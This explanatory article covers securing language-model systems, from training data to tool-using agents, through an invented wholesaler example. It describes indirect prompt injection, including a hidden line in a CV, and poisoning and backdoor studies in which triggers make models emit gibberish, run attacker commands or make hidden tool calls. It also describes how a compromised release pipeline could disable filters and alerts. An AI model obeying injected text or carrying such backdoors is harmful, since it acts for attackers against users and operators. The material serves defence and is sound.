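# Securing large language models from data collection to agents: least privilege, observability and traceability

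## What a language-model system is made of, and the three principles

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies use these models to answer customers, write software and, increasingly, take actions such as sending email or moving money. Securing a model means controlling who can read or change it and guarding against misuse. That work starts long before anyone types a question, because people can tamper with the data the model learns from, the files that store the model and the software around it. Much of the defence follows three principles that are older than language models. Least privilege means giving each person, program or agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Observability is how well a system's records and signals show what is happening inside it. Traceability is the ability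 to link an outcome to the actor, input, permission and version that produced it.

### From raw text to a working agent

Developers first collect more text than any person could read, much of it from the internet. They filter it, remove duplicates and convert it into a format that a model can learn from. Then, in pre-training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model practises predicting the next token across billions or trillions of examples. After a wrong guess, a training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strengths of the connections inside it. Anyone who copies the file that holds the weights has copied the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, a pre-training run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised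 chips.

The result, a base model, has broad knowledge but no training for any particular job. To fine-tune it for one, developers train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, or they reward it for outputs that people prefer and penalise it for others. Both methods change the weights again, so whoever supplies the fine-tuning material influences how the finished model behaves. An organisation can fine-tune a model that someone else pre-trained. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and adapt. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet.

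A model needs software around it before a business can use it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that connects several models to a chat window, web access and other programs. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) also count stored memories, monitoring components and human operators as parts of the system.

The input context is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation and anything else the surrounding software adds. Answering does not change the model's weights, so the context must supply any facts the model did not learn in training. One common method is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the context. A company can then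 correct an answer by editing a document, without retraining the model.

An agent is a language model with software that lets it choose and carry out actions through tools. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, for instance to read a customer's record. The software runs the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Tools usually need credentials, meaning keys, tokens or passwords that prove an identity and carry permissions. Once an agent can use these credentials, an error in the text it generates can lead to a mistaken payment or a deleted file.

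### An invented company and its boundaries

The example here is an invented wholesaler with 40,000 customers, most of them small shops that order every few days. It downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it on old support tickets. It keeps manuals, refund rules and delivery notices in a document store, from which its software retrieves passages. Its agent can read customer accounts, send email and issue refunds. Customers send 10,000 tickets a day, and the agent makes 12 model calls and 8 tool calls for each one. A model call is one run of the model on one context.

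| Invented company | Per ticket | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 1 | 10,000 | 3.65 million |
| Model calls | 12 | 120,000 | 43.8 million |
| Tool calls | 8 | 80,000 | 29.2 million |
| All calls | 20 | 200,000 | 73 million |

NIST, the US standards agency, defines an *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. In the invented company's system, these points include the site that supplied the weights, the old tickets, the document store, the inbox for new tickets, the agent's tools and the staff accounts used to administer the system. Published frameworks sort such points by lifecycle stage.

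A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parties that deserve different degrees of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises engineers to mark these boundaries when they diagram an application. Microsoft's *Trust boundary* lists firewalls, connections to outside services and the parts of a system that only administrators can reach as examples, and warns that attackers target such crossings most. A customer's ticket crosses a trust boundary when it enters the agent's context, and a supplier's manual crosses one when an employee adds it to the document store.

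### Why text can act as a command

Well-designed software keeps instructions and data apart. A database can accept a customer's name through a channel reserved for data, and it will not run anything typed there as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that language models have no such channel because they only process tokens and predict the next one. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents form a single sequence with no hard boundaries between them, and the same layers of the model process all of it, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) also explains.

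Prompt injection exploits this. It is text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction, although its sender has no right to give one. David C gives the example of a recruitment system whose developer has told the model to score each CV against the job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may act on it. The candidate needs access only to a document that the system will read, not to the system itself. Researchers call this variety indirect prompt injection.

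Developers can make such attacks harder by training models to prioritize the developer's instructions, marking outside text as data, and scanning for suspicious content. David C objects that all these measures impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none built in, and he doubts that a complete fix will ever come. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one shared space, unless something enforces a separation between them. The proof doesn't establish how often attacks succeed, and designers can still enforce limits by other means. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt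 Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

An attacker can also act earlier, through the training data. Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the model learns something its makers did not intend. It may create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present and that ordinary testing can easily miss. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also use "poisoning" for material planted in document stores and agents' memories, and stress that its consequences depend on where the material is planted. At the invented company, shopkeepers can add text to both the fine-tuning data and the agent's context without a login to the company's servers, because the fine-tuning data includes complaints from two years ago and the agent reads new ones.

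The harm an injection can do depends on what the model can access. In a chatbot with no tools, it may produce an embarrassing answer. In the invented company, it could produce a refund, because the agent can issue refunds that customers can't issue themselves. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer permissions than the program gets it to act for them. David C considers language models "inherently confusable", and advises designers to assume that an attacker may gain the use of any tool the model can call. Security then depends on safeguards in ordinary code, which limit the agent's actions whatever text the model has read.

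### Least privilege, complete mediation and fail-safe defaults

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for shared computers. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper uses an airline to show why users need different authority. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, but the airline may not let the agent print the whole passenger list, so that a police request for the list has to go to a manager.

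Their main reason was to limit damage, since an accident or error can harm only what the program can reach. Engineers now call this extent the blast radius. A second reason was that auditors have fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

Two of the other principles make least privilege work in practice. Complete mediation means checking authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed since then. In the invented company, complete mediation would mean checking all 80,000 tool calls a day, including the eighth call on a ticket whose first seven were harmless.

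Fail-safe defaults mean the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. The argument for this is that mistakes are easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission that staff need, the system refuses them and they soon complain. If the system instead allows everything that no rule forbids, a forgotten prohibition leaves access open, and normal use may never reveal it.

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that these rules suit agents because the underlying problem is familiar from conventional computers, which also store code and data in the same memory. Many software vulnerabilities came from this mixing. The paper proposes giving each task a temporary agent with only the data it needs, and discarding the agent afterwards.

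Complete mediation fits these systems imperfectly because, as Saltzer and Schroeder noted, it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. When the invented company's agent calls the refund tool, the credential on the call belongs to the agent, but the words that led to the call may have come from the developer, the customer or a document that somebody edited last week. A check on the credential alone passes the call in all three cases. Designers therefore need to narrow the permissions of agents that read outside text or record where the text came from, and preferably do both.

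Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Security requires preventing every unauthorised use, and it is hard to show that a designer has anticipated every threat. Some limits will fail, so the people running the system need a way to notice when they do.

### Observability, from control theory to software

The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the term "observability" in 1960. In control theory, it measures how well someone can infer a system's internal state from its outputs. For example, the state of a train on a track consists of its position and speed. The train is observable if it has a position sensor, because the change in position over time gives its speed. A speedometer alone is not enough, because calculating the train's position also requires knowing where it started.

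Software engineers later borrowed the word. O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?*, the opening chapter of a book by Charity Majors, Liz Fong-Jones and George Miranda, distinguishes observability from monitoring. Engineers who monitor a system predict how it might fail, choose numbers to watch, such as errors per minute, and set thresholds that trigger an alert. This works for failures they foresaw. Majors and her co-authors reserve "observability" for the ability to explain any state a system gets into, however strange, without first writing new code to investigate it. They work for vendors of observability tools, as they acknowledge, and competitors often use the word as a synonym for monitoring. The stricter meaning is more useful in security, where attackers look for failures that defenders did not predict.

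The raw material is telemetry, the data a system emits about its own behaviour. OpenTelemetry, a project that supplies software for collecting this data, defines a log in its *Observability primer* as a time-stamped message and cautions that logs usually lack context, such as where a call came from. A trace supplies that context by recording every step taken to serve one request and which step led to which. For one of the invented company's tickets, a trace would join 12 model calls and 8 tool calls under a single identifier.

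Language models are harder to monitor because a server can look equally healthy whether it issues the right refund or the wrong one. Similarly, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* shows that a prompt-injection detector can flag an injected instruction in the input without establishing whether that instruction controlled the response. To find out, an investigator has to connect the input to what the agent then did.

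### Traceability

Traceability lets an investigator start from an outcome and work back to what produced it. For one refund in the invented company, that means finding whose ticket prompted it, what text was in the agent's context, which rule allowed the payment, and which versions of the weights, instructions and documents were in use. Even with good live signals, engineers who understand the system today may be unable to explain today's refunds a month from now if the company has by then deleted its records or overwritten the old model.

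Traceability also depends on how the company assigns identities. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a "principal" as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore the unit of accountability. If thirty employees share one administrator's password, the principal is the whole group, and nobody can tell from the access log which of them made a change. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list accountability as a separate security objective. It covers the means to audit a system, undo its actions and assign responsibility, as well as provenance, which is the recorded origin and change history of data, a model or a piece of software.

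Recording break-ins cannot replace preventing them. Saltzer and Schroeder compared a system that only records break-ins to a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get at the papers but will leave visible damage. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that computer systems rarely used this approach, because a break-in seldom leaves physical damage and a clever attacker can erase the other traces, including the stored records of tampering.

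### Each principle on its own

Suppose someone finds wording that leads the invented company's agent to issue refunds no customer should get, and that this wording appears in ten tickets a day, or one in a thousand.

If the company has limits but no records, allowing only one refund per ticket, of at most $50, keeps the loss to $500 a day. But staff cannot find the ten tickets responsible among 10,000, so they can't recover the money or learn what to fix, and the loss reaches $182,500 after a year.

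If the company keeps full records but doesn't monitor them or cap refunds, the evidence of the attack is buried among 80,000 tool calls a day. Reading them all would take 28 clerks, each reading one call every ten seconds for eight hours. The refunds continue, at whatever size the attacker chooses, until an accountant notices the total.

If the company has an alert on total refunds but no way to trace the alert to a cause, staff learn on the first bad day that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is a ticket, an altered document or the model version engineers installed last week. The only safe response is to switch off automatic refunds for all 40,000 customers. When the company switches them on again, the wording that triggered the improper refunds still works.

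## Mapping where an attacker can reach the system

Before the invented company can limit access or decide what to record, it needs a list of the places where someone could interfere. Most published accounts of building a language model follow the engineers' order of work, so they group activities that one team carries out together into one stage. In *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) argue that this grouping hides differences that matter for security, and they redraw the stages with attackers in mind.

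In the paper's procedure, an analyst asks three questions about each activity: who can reach it, what they could read or change there, and what kind of access they have, meaning which privileges they hold and which identity checks they must pass. Activities with similar answers belong in the same stage. The analyst draws a boundary where any answer changes enough to alter the security concerns. Packaging a model file and signing it are separate stages because tampering with the packaging alters one file, while a stolen signing key can be used to make any file look genuine. The paper describes the procedure as a heuristic, so two careful analysts may draw different maps.

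### Four classes of attacker

Batzolis and colleagues sort attackers by the access they start with. External adversaries have no legitimate access and work indirectly, for instance by publishing text that a developer will later collect. Insiders, such as a bribed or hacked worker who labels training examples, can corrupt material as it is created. Supply-chain intermediaries control files on their way from developer to user. They include sites that host models and people who maintain software libraries. End users have valid logins and abuse the system through its normal interface.

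End users need their own class because perimeter controls do not stop an attack by a customer with legitimate access. The controls that apply to end users are checks on inputs and outputs, and limits on what the system may do on their behalf.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use seven attacker models instead of four. They separate people who control content the system will read, such as emails and tickets, from people who can influence training data. They also warn that one attacker can move between roles. For example, an attacker might start as an ordinary user, then plant text on a web page for an agent to find.

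### Why fine-tuning takes up two stages

Many frameworks treat supervised fine-tuning and preference-based alignment as one activity. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good answers. In preference-based alignment, people rank alternative answers, and developers often train a separate reward model to predict those rankings and score the original model's outputs.

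Supervised fine-tuning and alignment are exposed to different people and different attacks. The curators of the instruction-answer pairs can poison supervised fine-tuning by planting instructions in those pairs. In alignment, the people who rank answers or train the reward model could falsify rankings or put a backdoor in the model. A company that audits only its instruction-answer pairs would therefore miss corrupted rankings.

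### Four layers and 32 stages

Applied to the whole life of a model, the procedure yields 32 stages in four layers.

| Layer | Stages |
|---|---|
| Data (6) | Sourcing, cleaning, versioning, labelling by people, model-generated data, provenance records |
| Model (9) | Acquisition, pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, alignment, compression and merging, evaluation, packaging, signing, testing by simulated attack |
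| Distribution (5) | Registry, distribution, software dependencies, updates, bill of materials |
| Application (12) | Serving, answering, orchestration, document index, retrieval, monitoring, output filtering, feedback collection, use of several models together, input checks, agents' permissions, retirement |

Earlier frameworks merged thirteen of these stages into others or left them out. One example is updates, which often arrive automatically over a channel the customer already trusts, without the manual review that a first download might get. Another is compression. A model can behave well at full precision and differently once compressed, so testing the original does not cover the compressed version. Defences belong on the map too, because an attacker can falsify provenance records to disguise poisoned data, and very detailed records can reveal how a company's infrastructure works.

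### The software that runs the pipeline

Engineers use a further set of programs to build, test, release and monitor models, a practice known as LLMOps. Batzolis and colleagues divide LLMOps into 12 functions. They place these alongside all four layers, rather than in one box near the end as a conventional lifecycle diagram might, because the programs both apply the controls and collect the signals that would reveal an attack.

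They describe a hypothetical attacker who takes over the software that automates releases. The attacker could introduce a poisoned model, alter the version records so that the model appears to have passed its tests, switch off its output filters and silence the alerts. This single compromise would defeat least privilege, observability and traceability together. The same risk exists at any company where one administrator's account controls both releases and alerts. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend separation of duties to guard against privileged insiders. In this example, that would mean the account that installs a new model can neither edit the alert rules nor delete logs.

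### What the other frameworks are good for

The survey by Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divides the lifecycle into eight stages: data collection, pre-training, post-training alignment, packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting, tool use, and deployment and maintenance. Their map is coarser, but it lists typical weaknesses and defences for each stage, which makes it more convenient for choosing controls. It also includes eight questions to ask before launch, including which of the system's actions are irreversible, what untrusted content can enter its context, and whether staff could reconstruct an incident. The survey ranks deployments by how much authority the system has, so a public chatbot without tools gets medium priority and an agent that handles email gets high priority, even if attacks on the chatbot succeed more often.

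NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is most useful as a shared vocabulary. It gives each type of attack an identifier, so two teams can tell whether they are discussing the same one. For generative AI, it distinguishes attacks during training from attacks after deployment and lists four capabilities an attacker might have: control of training data, the ability to send queries, control of resources the model will read, and control of the model itself. It does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use. Batzolis and colleagues find the single training phase too broad because it does not separate labelling, alignment and distribution.

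The OWASP list for LLM applications helps a team decide what to fix first. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third. The seven lower-ranked risks are supply chain weaknesses, poisoned data or models, uncontrolled use of computing resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, flaws in the numerical indexes used for retrieval, and careless handling of the model's outputs. Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place, is largely a failure of least privilege, because the model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs.

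For this edition, OWASP (2026) compared experts' opinions with thousands of real incidents, and the two did not always agree. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard to stop injections, so that fewer successful ones reach public databases. That is plausible, but the counts would look the same if such attacks were rare, or if victims reported the resulting data leak without identifying the injection behind it. Opinion and incidents matched closely for sensitive information disclosure, so the evidence for its second place is stronger.

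ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, groups attackers' techniques under tactics, the goals an attacker pursues at each step, and adds countermeasures and case studies. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counted 16 tactics and 84 techniques in November 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the catalogue now changes monthly and that users can filter emerging techniques from mature ones. ATLAS suits the people who monitor a running system, since they can check whether their logs would reveal each technique, but it has no stage for retiring a model.

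A company can also start from its own design. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences and relates the threats to use cases, such as chatbots and agents, and to design choices, such as whether the model keeps learning after release. The invented company could go straight to the entries on fine-tuning, retrieval and agents. But it has to know its own design fully, and a lifecycle map is better at finding forgotten components.

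### Three handoffs of responsibility

Responsibility for a model passes from one party to another as the model moves through the layers. Batzolis and colleagues identify three such handoffs by comparing the EU's AI Act with NIST's voluntary risk management framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

Between the data and model layers, the data team gives the model's developers provenance records, bias assessments, consent documents and a summary of the training data. Nobody outside the organisation checks that these are complete before training begins, and later testing cannot fully make up for gaps in them.

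At the handoff from the model layer to the distribution layer, the provider releases the model with technical documentation and, where the law requires it, a declaration of conformity. The paper describes this handoff as the most consequential because the formal release moves accountability into the external regulatory chain. Any gaps in the documentation carry through that chain and cannot be repaired.

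Between the distribution and application layers, primary accountability passes from the provider to the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. As the paper interprets the Act, the deployer becomes accountable for human oversight, logging and telling users that they are dealing with AI. The provider still has to monitor the model after release and cooperate when something goes wrong. The deployer usually can't see the early decisions that the system's security depends on.

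The invented company is on both sides of these exchanges. It received its base model from a publisher whose training data it cannot inspect. It then fine-tuned that model on old tickets that its support department gave to its engineers. A small firm may make that transfer by copying a folder, without recording what was in it.

### Where the rules ask for evidence

In the same comparison, Batzolis and colleagues assigned 33 provisions to layers and asked whether each one shapes a decision or produces evidence. Of the 11 provisions on the data and model layers, 10 shape decisions, such as which data to collect or what the model should be able to do. All 22 provisions on later stages produce evidence, such as documentation, logs and incident reports. The AI Act backs many of these later duties with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover. An organisation could therefore meet every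 later requirement even if nobody had verified its early choices, and by then any poisoned data would already have affected the weights.

Part of this pattern follows from the sorting method. The paper places each provision at the stage where the activity it regulates occurs, so incident reporting can only appear after a system exists. Some of the classifications are also debatable. The count treats the Act's requirement for human oversight as evidence-producing, although a person who can stop a refund changes what the system does. The paper also describes the Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models as evidence-producing, yet two of those duties are among the 11 early provisions. Counting both as evidence-producing would make the split nine to two. The imbalance would remain, and complete paperwork from a supplier would still not show a deployer that anyone independent had examined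 the training data.

### What the full map costs

Batzolis and colleagues built their map by analysing earlier literature. They did not measure attacks or test the map in a working organisation. They place some known attacks on it, such as the malicious model files found in 2024 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, which fall across the stages from packaging to distribution. They present these cases as illustrations, not validation, and plan a companion study to test the stages against known threats. They also acknowledge that other analysts might assign some legal provisions to neighbouring stages, and that the map may be too coarse where little research exists.

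The other drawback is the effort required. The 32 stages, 12 operational functions and 9 categories of governance make 53 units. Asking the three questions about the stages and operational functions alone would produce 132 answers that somebody has to keep current. The paper therefore suggests starting with the four layers and three handoffs, then adding the 13 newly separated stages later. It suggests adopting the full model only as the organisation's security matures, though the organisation still carries the risk of any stage it skips.

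### A one-page map for the invented company

The invented company can fit the activities that matter most to it into 11 rows.

| Activity | Who can reach it | What they could read or change | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting old tickets | Customers | Text the model may learn from | Indirect, by writing a ticket |
| Selecting and labelling tickets | Support staff | The fine-tuning set | Login to the ticket archive |
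| Downloading the base model | Publisher, hosting site | The original weights | Control of the file before it arrives |
| Fine-tuning and testing | Engineers | New weights, test results | Login to the training machine |
| Updating software | Library maintainers, hosting site | Code that runs beside the model | Automatic updates |
| Editing the document store | Office staff, suppliers | Passages the agent retrieves | Staff login; indirect for suppliers |
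| Answering tickets | Customers | The agent's context | Support inbox, 10,000 tickets a day |
| Calling tools | The agent, and anyone whose text it reads | Accounts, email, refunds | The agent's credentials, 80,000 calls a day |
| Reusing new tickets for training | Customers, support staff | The next version's weights | Indirect, months later |
| Retiring a model | Anyone with an old copy or key | Old weights, live credentials | Access nobody revoked |
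| Releasing versions, setting alerts | Administrators | Every model, log and alert rule | Administrator login |

Customers can reach four of these activities without a server login: collecting old tickets, answering new ones, running the agent's tool calls and reusing tickets for training.

Reusing tickets creates a loop from the application layer back to the data layer. Batzolis and colleagues warn that hostile feedback can pass through it into later versions, but they divide the loop's analysis among feedback collection, data sourcing and an operational function rather than giving it its own stage. In a real company, those three could have different owners, so the invented company's map gives the loop its own row.

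The ten tickets a day whose wording wins an improper refund could also enter the training data if the company fine-tunes a new version each year on the past year's tickets. The year's 3.65 million tickets would include 3,650 bad ones, or one in 1,000. Suppose that, to improve quality, staff keep only the one in five tickets whose customers gave the top rating, or 730,000. Customers who received money they weren't owed might well be pleased, and if they all gave the top rating, all 3,650 bad tickets would remain and make up one in 200, five times their original share. Staff would need poisoning experiments to find out whether that changes the model's behaviour, but they can already exclude tickets with disputed refunds and record which tickets went into each version.

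Retirement needs a row because a retired model can still cause harm. Batzolis and colleagues point out that someone may be able to extract data from old weights, that forgotten keys may still work, and that an attacker can claim a retired model's old name. In the invented company, the weights might reveal details from customers' tickets, and an old credential might still issue refunds. If the base model's publisher gave up its name on the hosting site, an attacker could claim it, and software that still fetched files by that name could download the attacker's model.

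The company should revoke the old model's credentials on the day it leaves service and stop all automatic downloads under its name. Staff may still need the old version to explain a refund it issued last month, so the company should not delete everything at once. It can keep one copy of the weights where the live system cannot reach it, with a named person responsible for it and a date for its deletion.

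## Controlling who can change the training data, and recording where it came from

To protect a training set, a defender lists every person and program that can write to it, then limits what each can add and records what each contributed.

### Who can write to a training set

Web publishers can change a model's training data because developers collect their pages in bulk. People who comment on pages they don't own may be able to change it too. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 sampled pages. When they placed test comments in saved copies of such pages, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training set. Multiplying the three rates gives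 0.13%, or roughly one page in 750, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The team ran no tests on live sites, and another developer's filters could let through more or fewer comments.

Data vendors determine some of what goes into their customers' training sets. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI and agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that the data contain no known compromised material. Such a certificate cannot rule out poisoned data that nobody has found yet.

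Annotators, who label examples or rank answers, write directly to the training set. Batzolis and colleagues add that annotators also see the data and that an attacker could get in through the labelling platform.

When a developer trains a model on users' ratings, those users can change the training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could only send prompts and vote on the answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pieces of feedback, a tenth of them malicious. On multiple-choice questions, the model then chose a false statement about an invented animal 65% of the time, up from 5%, while its score on a general test barely changed. The model went back to its original answer when the questions were open-ended, so the 65% overstates the damage. Insecure programming habits carried over better to open-ended answers, appearing in 60%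 of them.

Other models can also change the training data, because developers use them to generate or rewrite text for it. Batzolis and colleagues warn that repeated training on generated text can degrade a model and amplify its biases. Rewriting doesn't reliably clean poisoned text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, about two-thirds of planted false claims survived it. Finally, the developer's own engineers can change the data, and their cleaning scripts can alter every record at once.

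### The 250-document experiment

Researchers have shown that outsiders can alter web-scale datasets. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, so whoever buys a lapsed address controls what later users download from it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that this kind of attack could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of captioned images, for about $60. If the list had included a fingerprint of each image, users could have detected the swapped images.

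It was less clear how much poisoned data an attack on a large model needs. Experiments usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model means an implausible volume of text. In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, or weights, from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random among the clean ones. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

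The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its input. The researchers measured this by perplexity, a score of how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably damaged text, and the successful backdoors caused rises of more than 200. A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

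The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

The study does not show that 250 documents would compromise a commercial chatbot. Its largest model was far smaller than leading ones, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. The team also did not test whether the pretraining backdoor would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into a training set, and argues that defenders have some advantage because they can inspect the data and the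 model after the attacker has committed to a set of documents.

### What the 2026 studies added

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour over the full course of training. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to train the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine.

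The 4-billion-parameter agent, trained on text that was 0.1% poisoned, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was ordinary text in the user's request. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string in other material the agent read. Both rates rose with model size. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests, so those tests would not have revealed the poisoning.

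This backdoor needed far more than 250 poisoned documents to work often. With the poison cut to 2,500 documents, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of requests containing the rare trigger, a result from a single training run. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour and is not a general threshold.

*SilentCall* (2026) tested how many poisoned fine-tuning examples it takes to plant a backdoor that makes an agent issue hidden tool calls. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data. It commonly took hold with about 1,000 or more, and adding clean data gave no protection.

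Some effects of poisoning fade with further training. Graf and colleagues used planted text to make models favour one company over its rival. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the preference of a 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found. The difference may arise because clean fine-tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions but rarely includes a backdoor's trigger, so it doesn't correct the model's response to that trigger.

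The invented company should therefore look at the number of bad tickets as well as their share, and not count on good tickets to dilute bad ones. Its 3,650 bad tickets were only one in 200 of the 730,000 selected for fine-tuning, but well above the thousand or so in *SilentCall*. Nobody designed the company's tickets as poison, and its model is different, so the comparison is only a warning.

### From the inbox to an approved snapshot

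The company first separates collecting tickets from approving them. One person or program puts tickets in a holding area, and somebody else decides which of them enter the training set. An attacker who takes over the collector's account can then add tickets to the holding area, but cannot move them into the training set without someone else's approval.

The approver can't read every ticket. If 1,000 of 730,000 tickets are poisoned, a random sample of 500 has an even chance of containing none of them. Limiting how many tickets each customer account can supply helps more. With a limit of 25 per training version, an attacker needs 40 accounts to supply 1,000.

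The company should also restrict write access. Most writers only need to add records, so their credentials should not let them edit or delete existing ones. A contractor who labels one batch of tickets should lose access when the batch is finished.

Once the approver accepts a set, the company saves it as a snapshot that nobody edits again and computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its contents. Any later correction produces a new snapshot with its own hash. The NSA recommends that whoever makes a revision sign it digitally.

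Engineers then record every transformation between the raw tickets and the snapshot. For each step, they note the hashes of the input and output, the script's version and settings, who ran it, and the number of tickets before and after. For example, when the company keeps only top-rated tickets, the count should fall from 3.65 million to 730,000. An unexpected count is an early sign that the script didn't work as intended.

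New tickets and ratings should wait in quarantine before reuse. The NSA advises organisations to handle user feedback to the same security standards as training data. If the invented company holds each ticket for 30 days, 300,000 will be waiting at any time. If a customer or accountant disputes a refund during that time, staff can remove the ticket.

Developers who collect from the web can apply similar controls. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from a page's main text and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Developers can also compare copies of a page from different times to spot additions.

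### What a hash proves

A program computes a hash from the exact contents of a file, and changing a single character produces a different hash. If today's hash of the snapshot matches the one recorded in March, the data are the same as they were then. Someone who can change both the data and the recorded hash could hide a change, so the company should store the two under different administrators. At 32 bytes each, hashes for all 730,000 tickets take up only about 23 megabytes, so the company can hash every ticket separately and see which one changed.

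A matching hash shows that the data have not changed since March, but not that they were good then. If the snapshot already contained the 3,650 bad tickets, the hash will still match. A digital signature adds evidence of whose key was used to sign the data, but an honest approver can sign poisoned data without knowing it. The same limits apply to signed model files.

### Write permissions for the ticket archive

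The invented company's archive has three areas: the raw tickets, the labels and ratings attached to them, and the approved snapshots.

| Writer | Raw tickets | Labels and ratings | Approved snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Add their own, through the inbox | Rate their own tickets | No access |
| Support staff | Add replies | Flag disputed refunds | No access |
| The agent | Add replies, marked as machine-written | No access | No access |
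| Labelling contractor | Read the assigned batch | Add labels until the batch closes | No access |
| Data engineer | Read | Read | Propose a new version |
| Approver | Read | Read | Accept or reject, without editing |
| Fine-tuning program | No access | No access | Read one named version |
| Archive administrator | Delete, with a second person's consent | Restore from backup, with a second person's consent | Manage storage, without approving |

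The agent is included because its replies become part of the tickets. Without the mark showing that they are machine-written, the company could train its next model on the old model's mistakes. The administrator must be able to delete tickets because customers may ask the company to erase their data. The log then records the deletion, and the engineer proposes a new snapshot without the ticket.

### Tracing a behaviour back to the data

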